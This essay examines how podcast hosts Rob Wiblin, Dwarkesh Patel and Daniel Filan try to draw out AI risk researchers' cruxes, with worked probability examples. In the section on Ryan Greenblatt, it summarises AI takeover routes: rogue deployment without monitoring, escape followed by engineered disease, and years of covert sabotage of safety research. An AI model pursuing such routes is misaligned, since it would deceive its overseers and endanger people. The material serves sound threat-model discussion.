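# How interviewers get AI risk researchers to say what they really disagree about

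## What a crux is and how to tell whether an interview has found one

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how large those dangers are. Some put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a catastrophe on that scale above 50%. Others, who have read the same papers and sometimes worked in the same organisations, put it at a few percent or lower. Long podcast interviews are one of the main public records of why they disagree, because a host with two hours can ask researchers to explain views they have merely stated elsewhere.

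Listeners to such an interview would most like to learn the guest's crux. A crux is a belief that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. In many interviews, the guest instead gives a performance, which is an answer shaped to look good or stay safe in front of an audience. It does not show what the guest's conclusion rests on. A performance need not be dishonest. Practised speakers have good-sounding reasons ready for most of their beliefs, and the reasons they give most fluently may have little to do with how they came to hold those beliefs.

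Three hosts who have interviewed many AI risk researchers, Rob Wiblin, Dwarkesh Patel and Daniel Filan, go about the job in quite different ways.

### The three shows

Wiblin is the longest-serving host of the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, which belongs to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. The podcast released its first episode in June 2017, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Wiblin had worked as an economist for Australian government agencies and led the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford before he joined 80,000 Hours as head of research in 2015. In the show's eighth year, the staff reported about 127,000 subscribers in an announcement titled *changes to the 80k podcast*. By 2026 Wiblin was co-hosting with Luisa Rodriguez and Zershaaneh Qureshi, and 80,000 Hours was presenting the podcast as a show about AI.

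Patel started interviewing writers and technologists in 2020, as a computer science student at the University of Texas at Austin. His show, now the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, was originally called *The Lunar Society*, according to his Wikipedia entry, *Dwarkesh Patel*. In *Dwarkesh Podcast Progress Update* he recalled that for at least a year he fully intended to wind it down and launch a startup. In the autumn of 2026 the Dwarkesh Podcast (2026) had episodes on the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and on Intel's chip factories, alongside many interviews about whether AI will soon automate AI research.

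Filan launched the *AI X-risk Research Podcast* (AXRP) in December 2020, while he was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021) lists three CHAI researchers as his first guests. He finished his doctorate in 2024. He also worked on risk assessment at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and METR's *Daniel Filan* page now lists him as a former employee. The podcast's episode numbers go up to 49, and most episodes each cover one line of research.

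### Cruxes and double cruxes

The word "crux" in this sense comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that taught workshops on reasoning. Duncan Sabien's *Double crux* (2017) explained CFAR's technique to readers of the online forum LessWrong. The version on CFAR's site uses the example of school uniforms. Suppose one person favours uniforms because she thinks they make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. If she learned that uniforms don't have this effect, she would stop favouring them, so whether they have it is a crux for her. Her partner opposes uniforms and doesn't believe they have this effect, but he would change his mind about uniforms if somebody showed him that they did. The question is therefore a crux for both of them, which makes it a double crux.

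They still disagree about uniforms at this point, but they now share two if-then statements (if uniforms reduce class distinctions, schools should require them; if they don't, schools shouldn't) and have a question that somebody could investigate. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien counts agreement on the if-then statements as winning, even if the pair never settle the original argument.

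An interviewer usually has one guest and takes no side, so they can look only for that guest's crux. A double crux needs a second person with an opposed conclusion, either another guest or a host who is willing to argue. CFAR distinguishes a strong version of the double crux technique, in which both people know it and have agreed to use it, from a weak version, in which one person tries to steer the conversation that way alone. Most interviews use the weak version. CFAR warns that when someone already feels under attack, a request to talk about the underlying reasons for their beliefs "sounds like a trap".

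Filan describes AXRP as conversations about papers that should give listeners some sense of why the author wrote the paper and how it might reduce the risk of catastrophe. Often neither is in the paper itself. In a machine-learning paper, the author defends a result, such as that one method caught more deceptive answers than another on a certain set of tasks. An author can publish for years without writing down whether they think deceptive AI is likely in the first place, whether the method would still work on a much more capable system, or what finding would make them abandon the whole line of work.

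Anyone who expects an attack also has a reason to hide which of their beliefs the rest depend on. Sabien describes a debater who buries the true crux in a list of eleven supporting points so that the opponent will waste time on the irrelevant ones. Other people don't know what their crux is. CFAR's instructors found that people can name their cruxes easily on some topics, but on others a position very quickly starts to feel fundamental, as if it rested on no other belief.

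### A worked example with numbers

The uniforms example is all-or-nothing, but AI risk researchers mostly disagree by degrees. Suppose researcher A puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and researcher B puts it at 5%. AI companies have made fast progress by training models on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematical proofs or code that has to pass tests. The host suspects that the difference between A and B comes from their views on Q, the claim that skills trained on these tasks carry over to tasks a computer can't check, such as judging which research project is worth a year's work. If Q is true, very capable systems may arrive before anyone knows how to control them. The host asks each researcher how likely Q is, and how likely a catastrophe would be if Q were true and if it were false.

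| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Q is true | 80% | 20% | |
| Catastrophe if Q is true | 30% | 21% | 9 points |
| Catastrophe if Q is false | 5% | 1% | 4 points |
| Catastrophe overall | 25% | 5% | 20 points |

The overall figure is an average of the two conditional ones, weighted by how likely the researcher thinks Q is. For A that is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%. For B it is 0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%.

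The gap between the two would shrink from 20 points to 9 if they agreed that Q is true, and to 4 if they agreed that it is false. Changing their mind about Q would also move each of them a long way. A would drop to 5%, where B started, and B would rise to 21%, most of the way to A's original figure. So Q is a double crux for practical purposes, even though neither would reach zero or certainty. The 9 points that would remain if they agreed Q is true show that they also disagree about something else, perhaps how hard it is to control a very capable system, and a good host would ask about that next.

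Now suppose the host had asked whether a leading AI company will sell shares to the public next year. A says 90%, B says 10%, and they argue heatedly. But neither outcome would move A from 25% or B from 5%, so the gap between them would stay at 20 points.

A question that matters a great deal to both researchers may still not be a crux, and this case is harder to spot. Suppose A and B each give even odds to an international treaty that slows AI development. A thinks the risk is 22% with a treaty and 28% without, and B thinks it is 2% with and 8% without. Policymakers should care about the treaty, but it doesn't explain why A and B disagree, since the gap between them is 20 points either way.

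Whether a belief is a crux also depends on the conclusion in question. In November 2026 Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, two researchers who forecast AI progress, expecting a debate. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) summarised their main disagreement as one about the chance that AI would speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil said about 20%, and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. But they agreed that the world needs a workable plan whichever figure is right, so the difference between their estimates was not a crux for that conclusion. Patel named another crux between them, about how well future AIs would treat people and how much we can learn from the fact that today's AIs mostly seem nice.

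### Views that rest on many small considerations

The main objection to looking for cruxes is that many views don't depend on any single consideration. In *Contra double crux*, Gregory Lewis (2017) argued that double cruxes are rare on topics where reasonable people differ, because a careful person's belief on those topics is the balance of many considerations. His example is belief in God. An atheist may think the problem of evil is the best single argument for atheism, but if he is persuaded that it fails, he will probably remain an atheist on other grounds. Similarly, a believer who came to accept the argument might well go on believing.

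A numerical example illustrates the objection. A's 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and B's 5% is odds of 1 to 19, so A's odds are a little over six times B's. Suppose this gap comes from ten unrelated considerations rather than a single question like Q, and on each one A reads the evidence as favouring catastrophe 1.2 times as strongly as B does. Together, the ten differences multiply to a factor of about 6.2, which is nearly the whole disagreement. If A fully adopted B's reading of one consideration, A's figure would fall from 25% to about 22%, narrowing the gap by about 3 points, compared with at least 11 when they agreed on Q.

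Lewis also complained that cruxes can be lopsided. He and Carl Shulman had a bet on whether a particular AI safety institute was doing good research, and Lewis expected to change his mind if he lost but saw no reason why Shulman should do the same. He also suspected that double crux conversations help people because they require goodwill and curiosity, which would help just as much without the technique. The good philosophers he knew did something simpler. Each side offers its strongest considerations, the two rank them by how much each would change somebody's confidence, and they work down the list, moving on when the next item looks more promising than the current one.

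The best reply comes from Eli Tyre, who developed much of CFAR's teaching on the subject. In *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, he grants that people often feel their beliefs rest on dozens of factors. But he thinks most of those factors are unlikely to point one way for one person and the other way for another unless something connects them. He calls this connection the "generating belief" and says it is the crux. If the differences on the ten considerations above were unconnected, and each were equally likely to lean toward A or toward B, all ten would lean the same way about once in 500 cases.

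Rob Wiblin's summary of an interview with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra contains a plausible candidate for a generating belief. In Cotra's experience, how worried people are about AI correlates closely with how much they think it will accelerate research and invention. Someone who expects an enormous speed-up will read evidence about job losses, weapons and laboratory safety differently from someone who expects a modest one. But a correlation across people doesn't establish that the belief is a crux for any one of them. Both views might come from temperament or from whom a person trusts, in which case changing someone's mind about the speed-up would not change how worried they are.

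Tyre's reply seems right in general, but interview guests are an unrepresentative sample. Hosts invite people because their views are far apart, so the rare pairs whose many small differences all point the same way are probably more common among them. There is also little evidence on how common double cruxes are. Tyre thinks that most disagreements contain one, another CFAR instructor has guessed that about one in twenty do, and Sabien concedes that the technique has not been formally studied. In *Gleanings from Double Crux on "The Craft is Not The Community"*, Sarah Constantin (2017) recounted a double crux conversation that she and John Salvatier held in front of CFAR alumni. She thought the format much better than a debate, but Lewis read her account and struggled to find a double crux in it.

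If no single consideration would change a guest's mind, a guest who is asked "what's your crux?" may make one up, and it will sound just like a real one. CFAR advises people who each have something like eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough to change their mind, to say so and carry on. An interviewer who accepts that answer has learned something true about the guest's view.

### Telling a crux from a performance

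A transcript contains only what the guest said, so a reader has to infer whether the host found a crux. Five signs help, and each has a counterpart that suggests a performance.

| Sign of a crux | Matching sign of a performance |
|---|---|
| The guest says that a different answer would change the conclusion | The guest defends the point at length but would conclude the same without it |
| The guest accepts the interviewer's wording of the belief, or corrects it until it fits | The guest swaps in a vaguer claim or answers a neighbouring question |
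| The answer includes something absent from the guest's earlier statements | The guest repeats a familiar passage from talks or essays |
| The guest gives the same answer elsewhere | The answer shifts with the audience |
| The guest later changes the conclusion when evidence on the point changes | The point falls, and the guest finds new reasons for the old conclusion |

A guest can easily say that a different answer would change their mind, but Lewis supplied a quick way to check. If giving up a belief would really make someone give up the conclusion, they cannot be surer of the conclusion than of the belief. Suppose a guest is 90% sure that governments should halt the training of larger models, and names as the crux a claim they are only 60% sure of. If that claim were a crux, the guest would have to give up the conclusion in the 40% of cases where the claim is false, so they could be at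 most 60% sure of the conclusion. Most likely the claim is one strong reason among several, and the host should ask for the others.

A guest who politely says "yes, exactly" to the host's wording gives weak evidence that the interview has found a crux. A correction such as "nearly, but the part I care about is how fast it happens" is stronger evidence, because the guest has to compare the host's sentence with what they think in order to correct it.

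The telling sign of a crux is a reason that a researcher first gives under questioning and repeats months later to people who would have preferred to hear something else. Novelty and consistency can seem to conflict, and neither is a reliable test alone, because a researcher who has already published their crux will have nothing new to say about it, and a well-drilled spokesman is consistent everywhere.

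A later change of mind is the strongest sign that an interview found a crux, because the speaker usually gives something up by changing their mind. But if they don't change it, that proves little, because the evidence that would change it may never arrive. People also make honest mistakes about their own cruxes. Sabien acknowledges that someone may see their supposed crux settled against them, find that their belief hasn't changed, and only then discover that they had other reasons for it.

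One of Patel's own interviews is a fairly clean case. In August 2026 he spoke with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, about recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, possibly speeding up progress. Patel was sceptical because, as he explained in his notes for the Dwarkesh Podcast episode, he expected shortages of computing power and of data from human experts to hold the loop back. He opened by asking whether AI research is checkable enough for the loop to get going at all, a question closely related to Q.

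Three months later, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected superintelligence by 2030, whereas early in the year he would have put it "at least the better part of a decade" away. He attributed the change to debates on and off the show and to AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answers. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he defended the new view against his readers' objections, but still held his older view that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less useful at work because of it.

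That is good evidence that checkability was a crux for him. He raised it before he changed his mind, and when the evidence on it changed, so did his forecast. He then stood by the forecast in front of sceptics while keeping the part of his old view he still believed. The August notes fit less neatly, since faster progress in mathematics doesn't obviously relieve a shortage of computing power. The whole account also comes from Patel himself, who wrote it for the audience he earns his living from.

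## Rob Wiblin's case for the cooperative interview

If asking people for their underlying reasons can sound like a trap, an interviewer might do better by making sure nothing bad can come of answering. Wiblin ran the *80,000 Hours Podcast* on that principle. In about 2021, he and his producer, Keiran Harris, explained it to two Georgetown University students who were starting a podcast. 80,000 Hours used the conversation to help launch a second show, *80k After Hours*.

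Wiblin thinks many people are wrong to expect a serious interviewer to expose the weaknesses in the guest's argument, or in the guest. Anyone with media training can deflect a hostile question, and plenty of people without it have learned to reveal as little as possible, so when the journalist pushes, the guest evades and nobody learns anything. Wiblin suspected that a friendly interview might get further even with Joe Biden, then US president. A host who accepts that the president won't discuss one subject may at least hear what he thinks about another.

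Fear also distracts guests. Guests who can't take anything back have to explain their views while working out how somebody might use each sentence against them. Wiblin has noticed himself doing this on shows that don't let him review the recording. Harris added that such guests are nearly always too cautious, because a bad remark could be a disaster, while a good one makes the interview perhaps 15% better.

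The right to cut a remark changes this calculation, as some invented figures show. Suppose a candid remark would make the interview 15% better but has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a scandal, and the guest would give up 20 good interviews to avoid the scandal. The expected loss is 20 ÷ 50, or 40% of an interview, so the guest keeps quiet. If the guest can read the transcript first and would cut nine in ten dangerous remarks, the expected loss falls to 4% and the remark is worth making.

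### Guest review and guest selection

Wiblin said guests could look at all the questions beforehand and strike out any they disliked. Afterwards they could read a transcript, cut passages and re-record sections. Harris told guests that the show never used anything they didn't want used.

Guest review creates a difficulty for anyone who reads the transcripts to find cruxes. The remarks researchers most regret are often the ones that could get them into trouble, such as an admission that their employer's safety plan rests on a guess, and these are some of the best evidence of what a person thinks. So the published version could lack the frankest parts of the conversation. Wiblin answers that guests who would never have risked such a remark live may decide later that it's fine. Neither he nor Harris gave a figure for how much guests cut, so it's hard to know how often that happens.

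Harris made cuts too, removing questions that went nowhere because the guest had no good answer or felt obliged to say something and gave a non-answer. That surely made the episodes better. But it's worth knowing when a guest can't answer a question about the foundations of their view, and listeners to the edited version never find out.

The arithmetic above also explains whom Wiblin left out. He avoided nearly all politicians, and people in powerful jobs with many stakeholders to keep happy. The interesting things such people could say are also the dangerous ones. Suppose half of an official's interesting remarks could get them fired, and losing the job would be as bad as the scandal in the example. Even if review catches nine in ten of the dangerous remarks, 1 in 20 of the interesting remarks is dangerous and gets through. The expected loss equals the value of one whole interview, far more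 than the 15% gain. Wiblin expected that such guests would either say nothing interesting or cut it afterwards. He noted their names and waited for them to resign or retire, since people can be much more interesting at 66 than they were while running part of the World Health Organization.

This fits badly with the Biden example. Wiblin's best argument against hostile questions is that trained guests can evade them, yet he also doubted that his own method would get a candid interview from almost any elected politician. His successes were mostly with guests who had less reason to be evasive. They are decent evidence that friendly interviews work well with researchers, but they can't show how much of the candour came from guest review rather than the choice of guest.

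Wiblin's tastes further limited his choice of guests. He wanted people whose way of seeing the world was worth learning, and he admitted that this had kept some views off the show. As an economist who is fairly positive about markets, he would have liked more guests who could argue persuasively against them, but he found it hard to pick any because the arguments seldom persuaded him. He had recently enjoyed interviewing Mushtaq Khan, an economist who favours more government intervention than he does, and hoped to do more interviews like it. A host who chooses guests he expects to find compelling will tend to miss the people who disagree with him most deeply.

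### Preparation, length and informality

Harris said they prepared far more than the average show, and often had five to ten pages of questions left over. They aimed to ask guests about things they hadn't discussed elsewhere. If someone had a new book, Wiblin let them appear on all the other podcasts first, listened to those episodes, and asked for their reactions to the points raised. Sometimes the episode opened with a recording of a lecture the guest had already given, so the interview didn't have to repeat it.

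He also learned to ask questions the guest could answer. For his early interviews, he wrote down whatever he most wanted to know, as if the guest were an oracle. People who work on animal welfare still wanted him to ask guests exactly how much weight each species should get, but no guest was likely to know.

The long sessions served the same purpose. Many guests have a polished 60 minutes that they repeat on every show. If they sit down for three hours, Harris said, they will have to say something new in the third. Wiblin added that reading the guest's book and arranging a time take the same effort whether the interview lasts 20 minutes or four hours. Three one-hour interviews with a well-rehearsed guest might produce the same hour three times, whereas one three-hour interview should produce two new hours, and the interviewer prepares only once. With inexperienced speakers, the team sometimes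 recorded for 10 to 14 hours to get a two-hour episode.

In *HugoB's Quick takes* on the EA Forum, HugoB wished Wiblin's episodes were about half as long, and someone replied with figures from an essay by Wiblin. Two-thirds as many people were listening between three and a half and four hours in as between 30 minutes and one hour. In the same essay, Wiblin wrote that the best moments often came after two and a half hours, once he and the guest had relaxed and gone off script. The figures show that people will sit through a long interview, but they don't measure whether guests become more candid. The only evidence for that is Wiblin's impression, though he has conducted a great many interviews. A guest who has run out of rehearsed answers may also be making up new ones on the spot, so an answer given in the fourth hour still needs checking against what the guest says elsewhere.

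Wiblin was deliberately informal. He joked and swore because he believed guests became candid sooner when an interview was unlike the ones they were used to. He also laughed at the grimmest subjects, which Harris considered a bad habit that put some guests off. He talked guests out of keeping notes in front of them because he had found that almost everyone sounds like a dull lecturer once they start looking at text. This is probably the simplest way to keep guests from performing, since without a script they at least have to reconstruct their thoughts.

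One of Harris's editing habits worked against all this. He liked to move the most engaging part of the recording to the start, and he was unhappy when Wiblin or a guest referred back to something they had said earlier, because that made the sections harder to rearrange. But comparing an answer in the third hour with one from the first is one of the most useful things a host can do.

### One objection and one reply

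When Wiblin disagreed with a guest, he objected once, let the guest reply, and left listeners to decide who was right. He had found that if he argued against a claim and asked for a response, the guest very often just restated it, and they were soon repeating themselves. He preferred to spend the time on the guest's other views.

There is some tension between this rule and his reason for recording long interviews, which was that he and the guest could respond to each other several times and reach considerations that rarely come up in other conversations. The two fit together if each round adds something new. When the guest merely repeats the claim, a host who wants the crux can still ask whether the guest's conclusion would change if the claim were false. That isn't a second objection, so Wiblin's rule allows it, though the rule doesn't prompt him to ask it either. (Whether it pays to repeat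 the original question is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

Wiblin acknowledged the rule's main drawback, which was that some listeners took his silence for agreement because he didn't end by saying he still disagreed. He wasn't sure what to do about it. If he said he was unpersuaded, he would have to let the guest respond out of politeness, and the guest would repeat the same points. He hoped regular listeners would pick up his views over time, but that doesn't help someone who hears only one episode because they are interested in the guest.

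Harris also disliked Wiblin's habit of asking compound questions, such as what a study found and what the guest wants to work on next. These questions lead to long speeches, and Harris wanted guests to stop every couple of minutes so that Wiblin could respond. They also let a guest answer only the easier half, perhaps without either person noticing.

By then the show had never held a debate, which was a serious gap for anyone looking for double cruxes. Wiblin had thought of arguing with a guest himself, or of mediating between two guests who disagreed, but the format scared him a little. He found it awkward to disagree with someone in front of a large audience and didn't know how hard to push. He put his reluctance down partly to "cowardice" and thought he should probably get better at disagreeing publicly.

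### What had changed by 2026

The podcast kept its long interviews, but Wiblin also gave more of his own views in other formats. Michelle Hutchinson, who took over the podcast's strategy in 2025 so that Wiblin could concentrate on hosting, announced in *changes to the 80k podcast* that he would record more voice essays, starting with one on how his forecasts for advanced AI had changed. Earlier that year, in *AGI disagreements and misconceptions*, Wiblin and Rodriguez (2025) played clips of past guests and discussed which of the guests' claims they accepted. In 2026 80,000 Hours released a solo episode in which Wiblin went through the 244-page system card (a developer's report on what a model can do and how safe it is) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Listeners can now look up what Wiblin thinks, which reasonably addresses the confusion about his silences, but they still can't tell which of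 a particular guest's replies he found weak.

Debates were still only a possibility in November 2025, when Hutchinson listed them as a format the team might try in the new year. Wiblin had admitted to avoiding them about four years earlier.

Wiblin's rule about guests with stakeholders seems to have loosened, or at least to have had exceptions. In 2025 80,000 Hours featured Neel Nanda, who was leading an AI safety team at Google DeepMind. Nanda had an employer who might mind what he said, though he didn't head the company. A biosecurity interview from January 2026 fits the old rule better, because Wiblin spoke to the guest just before he took the sort of job that makes people cautious, a secondment to the UK government. 80,000 Hours released the episode with a note that the views were entirely the guest's own.

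By late 2025, Hutchinson expected about 80% of episodes to deal with AI, and several listeners complained that those episodes had become repetitive. One suggested inviting prominent researchers who doubt that today's language models will lead to human-level AI. Wiblin replied that he needed "more unexpected guests" and points of view. But he also gave a reason for repetition that he hadn't offered in 2021, which was that an interview that covers familiar arguments very well may bore subscribers and still persuade people who come across it on YouTube. That may be true, but a guest can persuade newcomers with a polished presentation that doesn't reveal why they disagree with other researchers.

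Hutchinson wrote that Wiblin had often felt he had to rush episodes out and could usefully spend much longer on research and editing. In 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Producer* advertisement still named hosts' and producers' time as the biggest limit on episode quality. Hutchinson's announcement of the changes did not mention guest review, so it isn't clear whether guests still have the rights Wiblin and Harris described in 2021.

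### Greenblatt on how AI might take over

Wiblin interviewed Ryan Greenblatt in February 2025. Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris announced the episode on 8 July in *Ryan on the 80,000 Hours podcast*. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Wiblin asks how worried people should be about a company that has handed its AI research over to AI systems. Greenblatt replies that a takeover could become plausible quite quickly, but that he is very unsure how much intellectual work helps anyone seize power and where physical obstacles would get in the way. He then describes a "rogue deployment", in which AIs use the company's computers for their own purposes without anyone monitoring them.

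Wiblin then said that people who accept that a data centre holds billions of fast, superhuman geniuses with hardly any human oversight would surely accept that those AIs had plenty of ways to take over. He seems to have regarded this as common ground, but he broke off and asked, "Oh, no?", presumably because of something in Greenblatt's face. Greenblatt answered that how much cognitive labour helps with a takeover is "a big source of disagreement".

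He went on to list possible routes:

- The AIs invent something far beyond human technology, such as advanced nanotechnology, and gain military power from it.
- They become so persuasive that people act against their own interests, though Greenblatt wasn't sure this is possible.
- They escape, build up an industrial base of their own and kill most people with engineered diseases.
- They behave well for years while secretly sabotaging safety research, and people give them everything they need. Greenblatt thought this might be the most plausible route.
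- Countries build robot armies to compete with each other, and the armies suddenly take control.

The third route needs robots, or humans loyal to the AIs, to keep the factories running. Wiblin asked whether there wouldn't be many incredible robots by then anyway. Greenblatt said there might be, but he hadn't done all the analysis. He didn't know how many robots people would destroy once they suspected an AI was behind the diseases, or how much military force the AIs would need against the survivors.

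Greenblatt corrected Wiblin's wording, which is one sign of a crux. He had raised the same doubt a minute earlier, before Wiblin moved past it, which suggests that he took it seriously. Only some of what he said seems new. He joked that he should have brought his list of takeover plans, so the routes were probably familiar to him, but his admission about the robots doesn't sound rehearsed.

Wiblin didn't ask Greenblatt whether he would worry much less if intelligence turned out to be of little help in seizing power. The answer would have settled whether the value of cognitive labour was his crux. Greenblatt's list suggests that he would still worry, because in the last two routes people hand over the factories and armies themselves, so the AIs don't need to be very superhuman. The value of cognitive labour may well be a crux for people who are less worried than Greenblatt, but for him it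 seems to affect how and when a takeover might happen more than whether one could.

The passage also gives some support to Wiblin's belief in long sessions, although it starts only 18 minutes into the episode. In it, Greenblatt mentions the "many conversions" they had already done from AI progress to amounts of intellectual work, but in the published version those calculations come more than an hour and a half later. The editors must have moved the takeover discussion forward, so the two men had probably been talking for at least an hour when they reached it. 80,000 Hours later chose the passage for its *2025 Highlight-o-thon*.

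Wiblin kept some of his old habits. He combined two questions, asking Greenblatt about his own research priorities and about what everyone else working on AI should prioritise. He also let Greenblatt talk for what Wiblin called perhaps the hardest half hour to follow in the show's history, so that listeners could see how many factors were involved. Wiblin then tried to sum up for people who had got lost, suggesting that researchers had thought a lot about the speed of AI progress and found it hazy. Greenblatt disagreed that they had thought about it a lot, putting the total effort on this kind of forecasting at perhaps eight person-years. He said there is a very big disagreement about whether progress fades out around human level, and that it makes "a huge difference".

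Wiblin's most effective single objection came when he and Greenblatt discussed reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for right answers. Greenblatt had argued that AI might improve extremely fast within a year. He reasoned that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, seemed to have spent only about $1 million on this training for its R1 model, so companies could easily spend a hundred times as much. Wiblin objected that OpenAI had presumably spent far more than that on its o1 and o3 models, which weren't radically better than R1. Greenblatt replied that nobody outside OpenAI knew what it had spent, and that o3 was a big improvement on o1. He then said that if o3 had already used up most of the easy gains, "this story would go away".

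Wiblin raised one objection, and Greenblatt responded by naming a finding that would make him drop the argument. That is the clearest sign of a crux in any of these exchanges, though it concerned a scenario Greenblatt already thought unlikely.

Wiblin had less luck with a more important question. Greenblatt had been arguing the case for slow progress and called himself "such a bad bear", so Wiblin took over. He suggested that AIs might become superb at narrow tasks such as coding and still have serious gaps in the other skills an AI company needs. This is close to question Q in the worked example, whether skills learned on tasks that a computer can check carry over to tasks it can't. Greenblatt thought they might carry over to some extent, and that companies might also find ways to train on tasks that are harder to check.

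But he also described a route that needs almost no carry-over. Companies could train AIs directly on a research engineer's work, much of which a computer can check. They could also train AIs to predict the results of many small experiments, which might stand in for a good researcher's judgement about what to try. If he is right, Q is not a crux for his view that AI companies could automate their own research.

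Greenblatt then raised the obvious objection himself. He said sceptics would be screaming at him about all the other things people do, such as running a company well, where it takes a long time to find out whether a decision was good. Wiblin offered fundraising as another example. Greenblatt wanted to "put a pin in that", and Wiblin next asked how much computing power models use when they answer. Nearly half an hour later, Greenblatt brought up related doubts of his own about whether AIs can learn on the job and keep track of long projects. Wiblin asked him to explain the technical details, but didn't ask how much his forecast depended on whether AIs can do these things.

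## Dwarkesh Patel's case for heavy preparation and open argument

A host must know a guest's argument well enough to suspect that the forecast depends on a particular claim before he can ask about it. Patel studies the subject until he has his own view, then lets the guest attack it. In his 2024 *Dwarkesh Podcast Progress Update*, he wondered whether to go further. Instead of reading piles of material and hoping questions would occur to him, he could spend two weeks writing his own take on the most interesting question in the guest's field, then ask the guest to explain why Patel was "a total moron".

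The case for open argument is strong. If a host asks why someone expects fast AI progress, the guest can choose which reasons to give, and will probably choose the ones they can explain most fluently. If the host instead lays out an argument for slow progress step by step, the guest has to say which step fails.

To take an invented example, suppose the host thinks AI systems will automate AI research by 2030 only if companies can train them on research work (80% likely), computing power doesn't run short (20%) and the systems can manage without much data from human experts (80%). Multiplying the three gives about 13%. The guest's figures are 90%, 80% and 80%, which give about 58%. If the host adopted only the guest's figure for computing power, his forecast would rise to 51%, so they should spend the next half hour on that. A host with only a hunch that progress will be slow can't give the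 guest anything so specific to disagree with.

The exercise's main weakness is that it mostly reveals what would change the host's mind. The example also shows what would change the guest's mind, since the guest's forecast would fall to 14% with the host's figure for computing power, but only because the guest accepted the host's three steps. A guest who forecasts by extending a trend might politely criticize one step and never mention the trend. Patel changed his own forecast in 2026, partly because of his debates by his own account, which is good evidence that arguing with guests can reveal the host's cruxes. To find the guest's cruxes, he would also have to ask what his argument had left out.

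### A week of preparation

In *How I prep for interviews* (2026), Patel wrote that he spends about a week preparing for each interview. Historians and scientists are fairly easy to prepare for, because he can read their books and papers and write down questions as he goes. Many AI interviews have no textbook behind them, so he has to work out what to read. Before talking to Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, he didn't know what the company was working on, and the interview would have been less interesting if he had. Before asking Elon Musk about putting data centres in orbit, he built spreadsheet models and read papers about radiators.

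Other people help Patel prepare. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer episode he recorded when his book *The Scaling Era* came out, he said he tries to talk to a guest's colleagues to understand the field better. By 2024 three friends were also tutoring him in economics, computer hardware and physics, and he valued their reading lists as much as the lessons.

While Patel reads, he asks language models many basic questions, such as why something is true or what a confusing paragraph means. He also makes flashcards and reviews them with a program that repeats each card at intervals over several years. He started because he found it "kind of tragic" how little he remembered of subjects he had studied for the show. Interviewers need to remember this material more than writers do, because a guest won't wait while the host looks up what they argued in an old paper.

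Once he knows enough, he writes a "hot take". Sometimes he publishes it and sometimes he just explains it to a friend, but either way he has to work out how the evidence fits together. He thinks the most valuable exercise is to build what he is trying to understand, so if he needs to learn a common type of algorithm, he writes the code. When that isn't possible, he settles for a blog post or a spreadsheet.

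Patel's preparation to interview Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, shows why reading alone isn't enough. After days of reading, he noticed that he didn't understand how a reward changes a model's individual weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. When a model learns to predict text, the training program can calculate how a small change in each weight would change the error. In reinforcement learning, the reward comes from outside the model. If a model writes code that passes a test, nobody can calculate from that result how much each weight contributed to it.

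The usual solution is to calculate how each weight affects the probability of what the model wrote. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of writing solution A and a 40% chance of writing solution B. It writes A, which passes the test and gets a reward of 1. The training program can't trace the reward back through the test, but it can calculate how each weight affects the 60%, because that probability comes from the model. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that makes A more likely, in proportion to the reward. In symbols, the change in a weight *w* is proportional to *R* × ∂log *p*(A)/∂*w*, where *R* is the reward and *p*(A) is the model's probability of writing A. If the reward were 0, the weights would not change.

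This detail matters to arguments about how fast AI will improve. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model gets one reward at the end of a long task, and the program reinforces every step equally, including the useless ones. A host who knows this can ask how a model would learn from a task that takes a month, rather than accept "we'll train it with reinforcement learning" as a complete answer.

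### Which guests are worth the time

Patel chooses guests based on what he can learn, because he spends so long preparing for each one. In 2024, when he allowed about two weeks for each interview, he asked himself whether he would learn a lot in that time, and cared much less about whether he would enjoy the conversation. He often turns down influential people who ask to come on the show, and his audience doesn't seem to mind. His most popular guest is Sarah Paine, a historian few people had heard of, whom he found by asking on Twitter for someone to interview about the Second World War.

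But Patel does interview the kind of people Wiblin avoided in 2021, including Mark Zuckerberg and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. They have good reasons to be careful about what they say, so his preparation has to work on guests like them.

Heavy preparation also makes it riskier to invite a guest who might not interview well. If an obscure scholar froze on camera and Patel couldn't release the episode, he would lose a couple of weeks' work. He thought he would take more of these risks if he recorded more often. Running a business also took up his time. Less than half of his to-do list that week was reading or writing, and he thought that without the advertising, editing and logistics he could record an interview every week and still have time to write.

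Patel's reading outside a guest's field may be the most useful for finding cruxes. In 2024 he noticed that many AI researchers' views depended heavily on a race with China, and suspected they knew as little about China as he did. People talked as if the Chinese government could spend trillions of dollars on superintelligence whenever it liked. He suggested replacing "China" with "America" to see how naive this was. If someone announced that America was going to build a trillion-dollar computing cluster, anyone would ask who would build it and with whose money. He planned a trip to China to learn more.

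A guest is unlikely to volunteer a belief like this as a crux if everyone they work with takes it for granted. Patel could spot it because he had begun to wonder how China works. He still had to ask each researcher whether their conclusions would change without the race.

### Whether forming a view improved the interviews

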